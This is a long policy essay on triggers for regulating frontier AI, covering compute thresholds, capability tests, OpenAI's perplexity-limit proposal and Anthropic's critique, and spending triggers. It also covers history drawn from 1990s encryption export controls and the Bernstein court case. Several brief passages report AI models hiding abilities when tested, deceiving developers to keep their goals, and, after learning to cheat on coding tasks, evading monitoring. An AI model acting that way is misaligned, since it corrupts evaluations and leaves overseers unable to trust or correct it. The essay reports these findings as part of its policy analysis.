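For several years, a model's training compute was a good guide to its abilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, attributes this to "scaling laws," under which a model's errors in predicting text fall reliably as its developer adds compute and data. Models that predicted text better also tended to do better at practical tasks, so a regulator could roughly forecast a model's abilities from the compute and data used to train it.

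The link between training compute and capability began to weaken in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. o1 does better on many tasks when it has more computing time per answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed that month.

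Pre-training once took roughly 99% of a model's training compute, but by mid-2025 industry observers put the share of post-training at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to rise. If an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more ability than one used for pre-training, a rule that counts both equally will underrate models that rely on reinforcement learning. Counting compute for each model separately also leaves out how many small models a developer runs together.

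Caputo also suspected that pre-training was reaching its limits. That looks premature now, because OpenAI's pre-training has improved a lot in 2026. But he was right that developers would find other sources of ability.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The count includes post-training, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, adds that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26.

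McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. A lower threshold alone probably wouldn't have covered it in California, because SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. The company expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently. Suppose one developer needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach a given ability level, while another has better algorithms and needs only 5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would cover only the first developer. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover both, but also many weaker models.

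### What counts as training

A legislature that accepts compute as a measure still has to define it. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It also uses 1.5 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems, and loses 2 × 10^25 when the run crashes and restarts from a saved copy.

| Operations counted | Total |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 |
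| The above and the practice problems | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| The above and the crashed run | 1.15 × 10^26 |

A model might cross a 10^26 threshold only if all the compute used to train it counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states would define training compute differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Regulators might respond by auditing training runs, which would be expensive for both sides and might not make anything safer.

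A statute could deal with crashed runs and practice problems in a sentence each. Continual learning is harder. If a model keeps learning after release and the law counts all the computing used to run it, a popular model could cross the threshold just because many people use it. If the law counts none of it, a developer could stay under the threshold by doing much of the training after release.

The hardest case is a model designed by another model. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to find a much more efficient design, then trains a new model below the threshold. The law could treat the new model as covered because a covered model helped create it, but human researchers may have contributed too, and the new model may go on to design others. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised this as a hypothetical in 2025, but it is now a practical problem because AI does a growing share of the research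 at leading companies.

### Testing for the danger directly

A regulator could test for the dangerous ability directly instead of relying on a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. The result is directly relevant to the harm, but a legislature would still have to decide how large an increase is too much.

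Automated tests are cheaper, but they go out of date. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, used to be a standard measure of language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical maximum is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A law that set its threshold at 85% would have treated GPT-4 and every more capable model since as equally capable.

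The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by combining many tests into a single score, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains. It also reflects gains that don't come from larger training runs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before. But a general index is a poor measure of any particular danger, because a model with a modest overall score could still answer questions about viruses very well.

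Scores also depend on how testers run the model. More thinking time or better software tools can turn a failure into a success, so a legal test would have to specify both. If the test allowed ten minutes per problem but customers could buy ten hours, the result would understate what the model can do for them.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and they might then hide an ability or behave better than usual. Developers may also avoid a test that could bring legal duties, or run it without trying hard to bring out the model's abilities. Compulsory testing by outsiders would deal with the developer's incentive but wouldn't stop a model from hiding what it can do.

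Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a trigger requiring proof of danger comes too late. They want regulation to help the public and the government learn about dangers before they are obvious. Experts disagree about what would count as proof. Some experiments suggest that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but it is unclear whether models would do this outside the experiments.

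The classified benchmark in the US order of June 2026 avoids some of these difficulties. Federal agencies set the benchmark, so a developer can't choose an easy one, and secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmark predicts real attacks. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology could go undetected.

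### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that falls somewhere between compute and a test of ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. For each token in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

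If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, the geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call the loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mostly harness it. He published OpenAI's figures (summarised in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), which give GPT-3.5 a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 a loss of about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these losses use natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave the correct next token rose from about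 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% at 0.68 to 0.70.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit because it would treat efficient and inefficient developers alike, as far as pre-training goes. If a developer finds an algorithm that achieves the same predictions with a quarter of the operations, its training compute falls but the model's perplexity stays the same.

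Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar case on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to be shared because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. They write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of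 saying there are no limits.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and a cap would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning instead. He supports the first point by comparing loss with Anthropic's internal index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

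| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

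A supporter of OpenAI's proposal could answer that GPT-4.5 hadn't received the reasoning training that made o3 so capable, and might have overtaken o3 if it had. On this view, a limit on loss restricts what later training can achieve. That is plausible, but a regulator also needs to know what a model can do today.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would leave out. He fitted a simple formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

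Epoch index = a + b × loss + c × release date

The last term is the rate at which models improve over time if their loss stays the same. It came to 6.9 points a year, about 52% (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. If it does, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and companies might well make up some of the difference by putting more effort into post-training.

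The share of progress that comes from better perplexity also changes over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress in that period came from other sources. The score has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A limit on perplexity would have done almost nothing to slow OpenAI in 2024, but might slow it considerably now.

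### Comparing and manipulating the scores

OpenAI measures perplexity on private code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code, so the two companies' trends can be compared but their levels can't. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts. Scores per token are also hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2. The second has the worse score per token, but its total loss is 240, against 250 for the first, so it predicts the passage better. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character.

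Cheating is a more serious problem. A model that never uses the letter Z gives a probability of zero to every token that contains one. A single zero makes the product of the probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable. This trick would be obvious, but a company might find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to recover abilities its developer had hidden. These checks are much more intrusive than asking a company to report its model's perplexity.

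Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning suggests that a limit could make AI more dangerous. A model rewarded for high scores may learn to get them by cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could find better ways to train models while the limit was in force. Abilities might then jump as soon as the limit was lifted, or if someone stole the new methods.

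Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still support a limit, because gaining time now may justify some faster progress later, and the companies could improve the standard as they found its faults. Larsen and colleagues would also prefer to restrict research on pre-training algorithms. Their position seems reasonable if the limit is a first step, but Kaplan's objection would be much stronger if governments treated the limit as sufficient.

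The two companies disagree less than their posts might suggest. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses advances outside pre-training, and he never proposed relying on it alone. Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) identifies a more practical difference: Kaplan discusses evaluators who work inside the companies, while neither OpenAI post provides for outside checks.

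### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. The right threshold then depends on what crossing it requires. If it requires notifying the government and running some tests, covering thirty harmless models imposes fairly little burden. If developers have to wait for a permit, the same mistake imposes a heavy one. McCandlish's disclosure is therefore a strong argument against using 10^26 as a filter, but a weaker one against a lower threshold with light duties.

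Regulators also need a way to catch models that a filter misses, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the law suggests, because officials with few staff need a simple way to decide where to look.

Legislators could update the compute threshold, but they would first have to decide whether it should cover every model with a certain dangerous ability or only the most advanced models, because one threshold cannot do both for long. Suppose training efficiency doubles every year, so that a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. To keep covering every model with the dangerous ability, legislators would have to lower the threshold by three-quarters, and it would apply to more and more developers. If they wanted to cover only the most advanced models,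 they might have to raise it.

Another option is to combine compute with cost. A late amendment to SB 1047 limited it to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, so that the bill wouldn't cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price halves, the same run costs about $69 million and the law no longer covers the model, although it is no safer. Adding a cost test reduces the burden on smaller developers, but leaves more of the dangerous models unregulated.

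### Whether spending is easier to measure

A trigger based on a company's research spending avoids several of the problems with counting compute. The company doesn't have to assign each operation to a particular model, so the total includes spending on crashed runs, practice problems, unsuccessful experiments and hundreds of small models run for research. Companies already keep accounts, and auditors know how to check them.

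Still, spending can be hard to measure. Suppose a developer pays $2.4 billion for chips that will last four years and spends $300 million a year on research staff. If the law counts the chips when the developer buys them, its spending that year is $2.7 billion. If the law spreads their cost over four years, as accountants normally do with equipment, the figure is $900 million, below the $1 billion threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. If half the chips serve customers rather than research, it falls to $600 million. A company that designs its own chips would also have to decide what price to charge its research division for them.

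These disputes matter less if few companies are near the threshold. Any sensible accounting rule will cover a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research and exclude a university laboratory. By contrast, McCandlish's figures suggest that many leading models are below the 10^26 compute threshold, so a small change in definition could decide whether some of them are covered. For now, spending is probably the easier way to identify the leading companies.

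Research spending is much less useful for deciding what to do about a particular model. It could justify sending evaluators to a company, but they would still need tests, with all their problems, to find out whether the model it plans to release next week would help someone build a weapon. Better algorithms also weaken spending triggers, because a newcomer may be able to build a dangerous model for less than the threshold.

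## Does a control hold once others can build the same thing?

A newcomer who builds a dangerous model cheaply may also be in another country, where the rule doesn't apply. The United States faced this problem with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For about fifty years after the Second World War, the US government restricted exports of encryption, mainly so that it could keep reading foreign communications. By the 1990s, companies in dozens of countries were selling encryption products, and anyone could copy the software over the internet.

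### The encryption rules of the 1990s

The State Department kept encryption on its list of munitions, so an exporter usually needed a separate licence for each product and customer. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that approval could take months, and that software companies selling through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. In 1992, the government agreed to approve products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council committee that studied the rules for Congress could find no analytical basis for this number and guessed that it was a political compromise (*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996).

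Later that year, the government offered to let companies export much stronger encryption if the keys were recoverable, meaning that someone kept a spare key the authorities could obtain. Few customers wanted this, and the government gradually gave up on it. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* and on Diffie and Landau.

| Year | What US companies could export |
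| --- | --- |
| 1992 | Products with approved algorithms and keys of up to 40 bits, after a simplified review |
| 1996 | Any key length with recoverable keys; 56 bits without them, if the company promised to develop a recoverable product within two years |
| 1998 | 56 bits to almost any country after one review, with no promise |
| 2000 | Any key length to private customers in almost any country after one review; retail products to foreign governments too |

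A key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values. To try every 40-bit key, a computer making a million guesses a second needs

2^40 / 10^6 ≈ 1.1 million seconds ≈ 13 days.

A 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible values, so the same computer would need almost 2,300 years.

By the mid-1990s, students could break 40-bit encryption keys. In January 1996, an MIT undergraduate did it in eight days with one $83,000 computer. A year later, a Berkeley student did it in 3.5 hours with a network of 250 computers, according to *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning, 1997). Denning also cites an estimate by seven cryptographers that a $10,000 machine could find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes and a 56-bit key in 18 months, and that a $10 million machine could find a 56-bit key in six minutes.

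The 40-bit limit therefore gave users little protection, but it wasn't ideal for spies either. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording or discard it. If even a few percent of the world's messages had used weak encryption, sorting them would have become much harder.

### Counting the foreign products

American companies argued that the controls were pointless because foreign customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) lists 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit US standard. The researchers got these figures by updating an existing database at George Washington University. They searched the web, read trade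 magazines and asked for information on mailing lists.

The survey showed that foreigners could make encryption products, but it did not measure how many people used them. Some of the growth came from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the researchers discovered five products from a single company. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that lobbied for looser controls, paid part of the survey's cost, and two of the five researchers worked for an American security company.

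Many of the products may not have been very secure. The National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals for products in an earlier version of the database and found a British product that accepted a one-character key. But it had no reason to think that specialised American security products were better on average.

The examples of individual companies are more convincing evidence that customers could get strong encryption despite the controls. Brokat, a German company that started in 1994, entered online banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, according to a US advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Other foreign companies sold add-ons that strengthened the encryption in American browsers. Denning describes one called SafePassage, which gave the 40-bit versions of these browsers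 a 128-bit connection.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the count while governments were considering whether to require "backdoors" for the police. They asked readers of Schneier's blog for suggestions, then searched Wikipedia and app stores. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. They saw no difference in quality between American and foreign products, but they relied largely on marketing material.

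Both surveys missed products, so the fall from 805 foreign products to 546 doesn't show that the foreign industry shrank. Schneier and colleagues write that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions did nothing to reduce availability around the world. That claim is too strong, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. There might have been fewer, since Brokat owed its start to the controls.

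### Whether the controls worked

Intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected to lose access to foreign communications eventually. They wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, so the fairest measure of the controls is how long they delayed it.

The council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption. More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into everyday software. People could download a separate encryption program, but this was less convenient and fewer people did it. Diffie and Landau, who wanted looser controls, accept that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

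The export controls worked largely by changing what people got by default. US law never limited the encryption Americans could use at home, but many ended up with the weaker export version. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want the expense of supporting two versions of a product. Netscape limited its online browser to 40-bit encryption, because foreigners could download it, and sold a stronger version in a box for the American market. Most Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers could replace but often wouldn't.

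It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the controls. In December 1996, only about 10% of public websites offered encrypted connections, and many businesses hadn't thought much about security. Comparing foreign countries with the United States doesn't settle the question either, because the controls weakened American products too.

The export controls also had the least effect on the most capable targets. Major powers already had their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, while ordinary businesses had to manage with less protection. The council describes a break-in at a multinational's customer support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have reduced the damage, but the export rules made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

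The policy broke down as online commerce made encryption essential and open-source software became common. Officials could refuse a licence to Microsoft, but an open-source program might come from a loose group of volunteers in several countries. Diffie and Landau argue that the controls had depended on an identifiable manufacturer the government could hold accountable. So the rules covered a technology, but they worked best while a few companies produced most of it. Courts had also begun to question whether the government could stop people from publishing source code, and a bill to loosen the controls was moving through Congress. The government agreed to loosen them in September 1999 and issued the new rules in January 2000.

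The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) argued that export controls on encryption could still be very effective, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and most other countries with the necessary skills were friendly. But by then the bureau was doing more to monitor exports than to prevent them. In the year to September 2000, it denied only 9 of the 1,094 licence applications it processed and returned another 243 without a decision.

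### The cost in 2015

The weak encryption outlasted the rules that required it. In the 1990s, the designers of the protocol that secures web connections included an "export mode" with short keys. They left it in after 2000 because some software still needed it. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that experts thought this was harmless because browsers and servers were supposed to agree on strong encryption if both could use it, and almost no servers were believed to still offer export mode.

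In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. Someone who could intercept a connection could trick both sides into using export mode, then break the 512-bit key in about seven hours for about $100. CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015), from a Princeton research centre, reported that about 12% of popular websites were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of all sites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

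A second attack, Logjam, exploited export mode in a different method of agreeing on keys. In that mode, many servers used the same few 512-bit prime numbers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that after a week of computing on each of the two most common primes, it took about a minute to break a connection that used either one. Among the million most popular sites, 8.4% of those that used encryption were vulnerable.

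The export rules were only partly to blame. FREAK also relied on programming errors, and engineers had had 15 years to remove export mode. But without the rules, attackers would have had no export mode to exploit. Some proposed AI controls carry a similar risk. If AI chips needed a valid licence to keep running, someone who stole the keys used to issue licences might be able to shut down a data centre.

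### Chips can't be copied

Chip controls are much more promising than encryption controls because chips are harder to smuggle in useful quantities. An encryption program fitted on a floppy disk, and anyone who smuggled one copy into a country could make a million more. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, and a smuggler has to bring in every one. The chips also become outdated, so a developer has to keep finding new ones.

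Export controls on chips have a mixed record. After the first US controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits, and the Commerce Department took a year to restrict those too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

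Smuggling is another problem. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. The US government has also loosened the controls itself. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is much better than the chips Nvidia had recently been allowed to sell in China. The November 2026 rule on sales to data centres abroad suggests that officials were still looking for gaps four years after the controls began.

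Still, the controls seem to have hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In the long run, the controls may help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which gain customers who would have preferred to buy from Nvidia. Encryption controls helped Brokat in the same way, but a chip factory is far harder to build than a software company.

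### Distillation and open weights

Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, and a rival may not need them if it can distil the model from its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which could look like ordinary use. A limit on each account would do little, so the developer has to work out which accounts belong together. The rival still needs chips to train and run its own model, so chip controls still matter, but distillation can save it a lot of research.

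Hosted models are easier to control than 1990s software because their developers can switch them off. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks this achieved little. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three. Around the same time, the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released capable new models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, that people could run themselves.

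This evidence is suggestive at best, because ten attempts are too few to show which model is better and Mythos Preview was not one of the two models in the order. Krikorian accepts that the Chinese releases don't prove parity and that an export control can gain some time. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading American ones, so switching off an American model probably gains months, whereas the encryption controls gained decades.

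A delay of a few months could be valuable if people used it to fix vulnerable software. Mythos Preview had helped Mozilla find 271 bugs, which Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs to open-source projects, but the projects had patched only 97 (about 6%). More time would help them catch up, but disabling the models took a useful tool away from people looking for bugs. Krikorian has an interest in this argument because Mozilla had early access, but the argument is sound. A control that let trusted defenders keep using the models would make better use of the delay.

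### China's draft export list

American controls would be harder to get around if other countries restricted the same technology. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, says China would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

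AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft AI export controls cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exclude access through programming interfaces, where the developer keeps the weights. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to protect weights, but foreign companies could still try to distil a Chinese model through its interface.

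The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, even though the list isn't final yet.

China could go further and restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, including open ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described talks about this, under way since June. Officials had not decided anything, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Under the strictest option, foreigners would lose an important alternative to American models. But that choice would depend on Beijing's interests, and the models already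 published would remain available.

### Developers can move too

A country's rules on developers can stop applying to a company that moves abroad. Schneier and colleagues give the example of Silent Circle, an encryption company that moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. The same year, the anonymous developers of the encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it, and programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it under other names.

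A company could also stay in the country and have the restricted work done abroad. The National Research Council noted that an American company could legally sell the source code of a product without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists who would develop new encryption software.

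AI companies have started to move as well. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In response, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with China's export rules. China has since gained a more direct way to stop individual developers from taking technology abroad. A decree in force since September 2026 lets officials restrict the travel of citizens whose violations of technology-export rules may endanger national security in industry or technology, according to the law firm CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

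A frontier developer would find it harder to move than Silent Circle did, because it needs enormous data centres and hundreds of specialists. A government can also make relocation less useful by regulating everyone who sells in its market, as the EU AI Act does, although this does little to constrain a developer that only publishes weights abroad.

Foreign rivals weaken some rules much more than others. A rule that withholds a model because it can plan cyberattacks loses most of its value once an equally capable model is free to download. But a rule that makes a company isolate its test systems still prevents that company's AI agents from breaking into a hospital, whatever foreign developers do. Duties to protect model weights fall in between. They matter most while a model is ahead of its rivals, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without needing the chips, the researchers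 or the months of training.

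## What courts allow: the encryption cases and after

While American companies lobbied against the encryption controls, a few programmers challenged them in court under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. They argued that requiring a licence to export software was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they say or publish something. American courts tolerate prior restraints less than almost any other limit on speech. If publishing a model's weights counts as speech, a developer could use the same argument against a law that required a licence to release them.

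### Bernstein and Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. US export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the message. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show this. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, notes that the source code, the human-readable text of the program, filled fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until someone added one.

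*Bernstein wins, sort of* (Brockmeier, 2003) reports that Bernstein asked the State Department in June 1992 whether he could post the Snuffle code to an internet newsgroup. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and he would need a licence. It took the same view of his academic paper and a set of instructions in English, and changed its position on the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

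In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel became the first judge to rule that source code is speech under the First Amendment, comparing programming languages to German and French. That December, she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. But President Clinton had just moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge new rules. Patel struck those down in August 1997, although her order was on hold while the government appealed.

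In May 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's decision two to one. Less than five months later, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion, which then no longer bound any court. The rehearing never took place. In January 2000, the Commerce Department began letting people post open-source encryption code if they notified the government, and in April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel.

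The court record contradicts the claim by the law professor Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, that the State Department settled with Bernstein before the rehearing. The chronology that Bernstein compiled from the docket, in *Bernstein v. United States*, lists 65 numbered entries after the case went back to Patel, including a new complaint in January 2002. At a hearing that October, a government lawyer said that researchers working together at a conference would not have to email officials whenever they changed an algorithm, and that the government would not enforce several other parts of the rules.

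Patel then dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that she ruled for the government on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the rules threatened him. Brockmeier dates that ruling to 28 July and describes a further dismissal in October. That month, in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) quoted Patel as saying that he could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement".

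McCullagh (2003) reported in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* that Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government had kept changing the rules to derail his case. Bernstein mostly got what he wanted, but other programmers got no ruling they could rely on. The same could happen to an AI developer, because an agency that expects to lose can withdraw or soften its rule before a higher court decides, and then write a slightly different one.

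### Why the encryption licence failed in 1999

Fletcher first had to decide whether the case involved speech. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. She replied that a computer can't run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine follows. Programmers also write source code for people to read. Cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and other experts can test an idea by running the code. She also rejected the view that a text loses protection if it has any practical function. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this shouldn't allow the government to license talking.

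She also thought the licensing rules hardly limited officials, who could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Such a power can make people censor themselves even if officials never abuse it, and there was evidence that encryption companies avoided criticising the regulators they depended on.

Fletcher compared the encryption rules with the procedural safeguards the Supreme Court had set out for this kind of scheme in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case.

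| Safeguard from *Freedman* | Encryption rules in 1999 |
| --- | --- |
| A decision within a short, fixed time | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred an application to the president, and none on internal appeals |
| Prompt review by a court | No court review |
| The censor goes to court and proves its case | Fletcher did not decide whether the government had to do this |

The rules failed on the first two, which was enough. She stressed that her ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code.

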